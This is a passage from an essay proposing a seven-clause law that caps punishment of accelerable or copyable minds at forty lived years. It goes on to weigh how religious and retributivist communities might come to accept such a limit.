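1. No court of ours may make anyone live through more than forty years of punishment. We count the years as the prisoner lives them, and we count all of the prisoner's crimes together.
2. No punishment may include torment, even for a day.
3. No prisoner's mind may run faster than the minds of the people who would hear an appeal.
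4. Punishment ends early if the prisoner can no longer understand what it is for. We will not repair, reset or copy a mind in order to punish it for longer.
5. These limits cover everything we make a person undergo because of a crime, whatever we call it.
6. This law limits our courts. It does not say what anyone deserves. We leave any remainder to God, or leave it unpaid.
7. We may lower the limit at any time. If we raise it, the new limit applies only to crimes committed at least forty years after the vote.

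The sixth clause probably does most to make the cap acceptable. A member convinced that the offender deserves 1,000 years can vote for the cap without changing that belief, just as people who think a murderer deserves death can support a state that never executes. The clause follows Ristroph in treating the cap as a limit on power. Religious members may have a further reason to accept the cap. Scholar of the House's *The Death Penalty, Mercy and Islam* does not oppose execution in every possible case, but it expresses deep suspicion of a state willing "to share the seat of judgment with God". A state that set out to impose 1,000 years of punishment would deserve at least as much suspicion.

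The fifth clause responds to the murderer in the rabbinic cell and to the discretionary penalties of Islamic law. Without it, officials could release the prisoner after forty years and begin 960 years of "protective supervision". The clause would still let the community store a dangerous offender indefinitely, because a paused mind lives through no years. Storage would cause no suffering, but it may be close to killing, and the community would need a separate law about it. The seventh clause is included because earlier restraint in punishment has sometimes been undone. Its delay would keep an angry majority from raising the limit for a crime that has just happened.

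The figure of forty is the easiest part to dispute. Members who are unsure of the right amount could settle on forty years or 400, depending on how much worse they think it is to punish too much than too little. An outsider should be willing to bargain over the number, because getting everyone to accept a fixed, fairly low limit is worth far more than holding out for a better one that nobody adopts. A limit of 100 lived years would still remove nine-tenths of the proposed sentence, and it would still hold for an offender with a million victims.

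Retributivists will object, as they can to any maximum, that the very worst criminals would receive the same punishment as some who are less bad. This is a real drawback, but a familiar one. Where life imprisonment is the most severe penalty, someone who murdered two people can receive the same sentence as someone who murdered twenty, and under Deuteronomy a judge could order no more than forty strokes for anyone. Separate convictions for each wrong can still mark the difference between such offenders.

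### Who would accept it

The draft should appeal most to communities that admit they may be wrong about how much suffering is deserved. It should also appeal to those whose tradition already sets a fixed maximum or prefers to err toward leniency, because their members could adopt it as an application of their own law. Communities that expect God to complete whatever justice human courts leave unfinished also have little reason to resist it, so a belief in hell can make an earthly cap easier to accept. Communities that follow the Mishnah's limit of twelve months in Gehenna would presumably consider even forty years a long punishment.

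A community that believes God has commanded 1,000 years for this crime is much harder to persuade, because its members see a cap as disobedience. Under An-Na'im's approach, the outsider, or preferably a respected member, could instead leave the penalty in the law and argue for conditions on its use, such as proof beyond all doubt and a judge who is certain that the prisoner will survive with an intact mind. If nobody could ever meet those conditions, they would work much like a cap, though a later generation could decide that they had been met.

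Some communities would be consistent in rejecting the draft. Suppose the members have no doubts, no scripture and no belief that even the worst offender keeps a claim to decent treatment. They think that the suffering itself is owed, that failing to inflict it would be a grave injustice, and that it doesn't matter who inflicts it. An outsider reasoning from conjecture must admit that these beliefs do not support a cap. The outsider could still try to change the beliefs or stop the punishment by other means, but neither would be an argument in the community's own terms.

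In other communities, talk of desert may mainly express fear or hatred of some group. Badano and Nuti's warning applies to them, since a better account of desert will not remove the fear. One sign would be members wanting 1,000 years of punishment for an outsider's crime but twenty for the same crime by a neighbour. This is inconsistent with Nozick's account of retribution, which requires general principles, and pointing that out might persuade the members who sincerely hold the retributive view.

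Even in the favourable cases, change was slow. The maxim about doubt took about two centuries to become settled law, and the rabbinic reading of "an eye for an eye" probably took longer. At a million times normal speed, a single machine could carry out 1,000 sentences of 1,000 years in one calendar year, or 200,000 of them in two centuries. An outsider might therefore do best to ask for the third clause first. The community could accept it without giving up any deserved punishment, and if it changed its mind after two centuries, a prisoner sentenced today to 1,000 years would have served only 200 of them.
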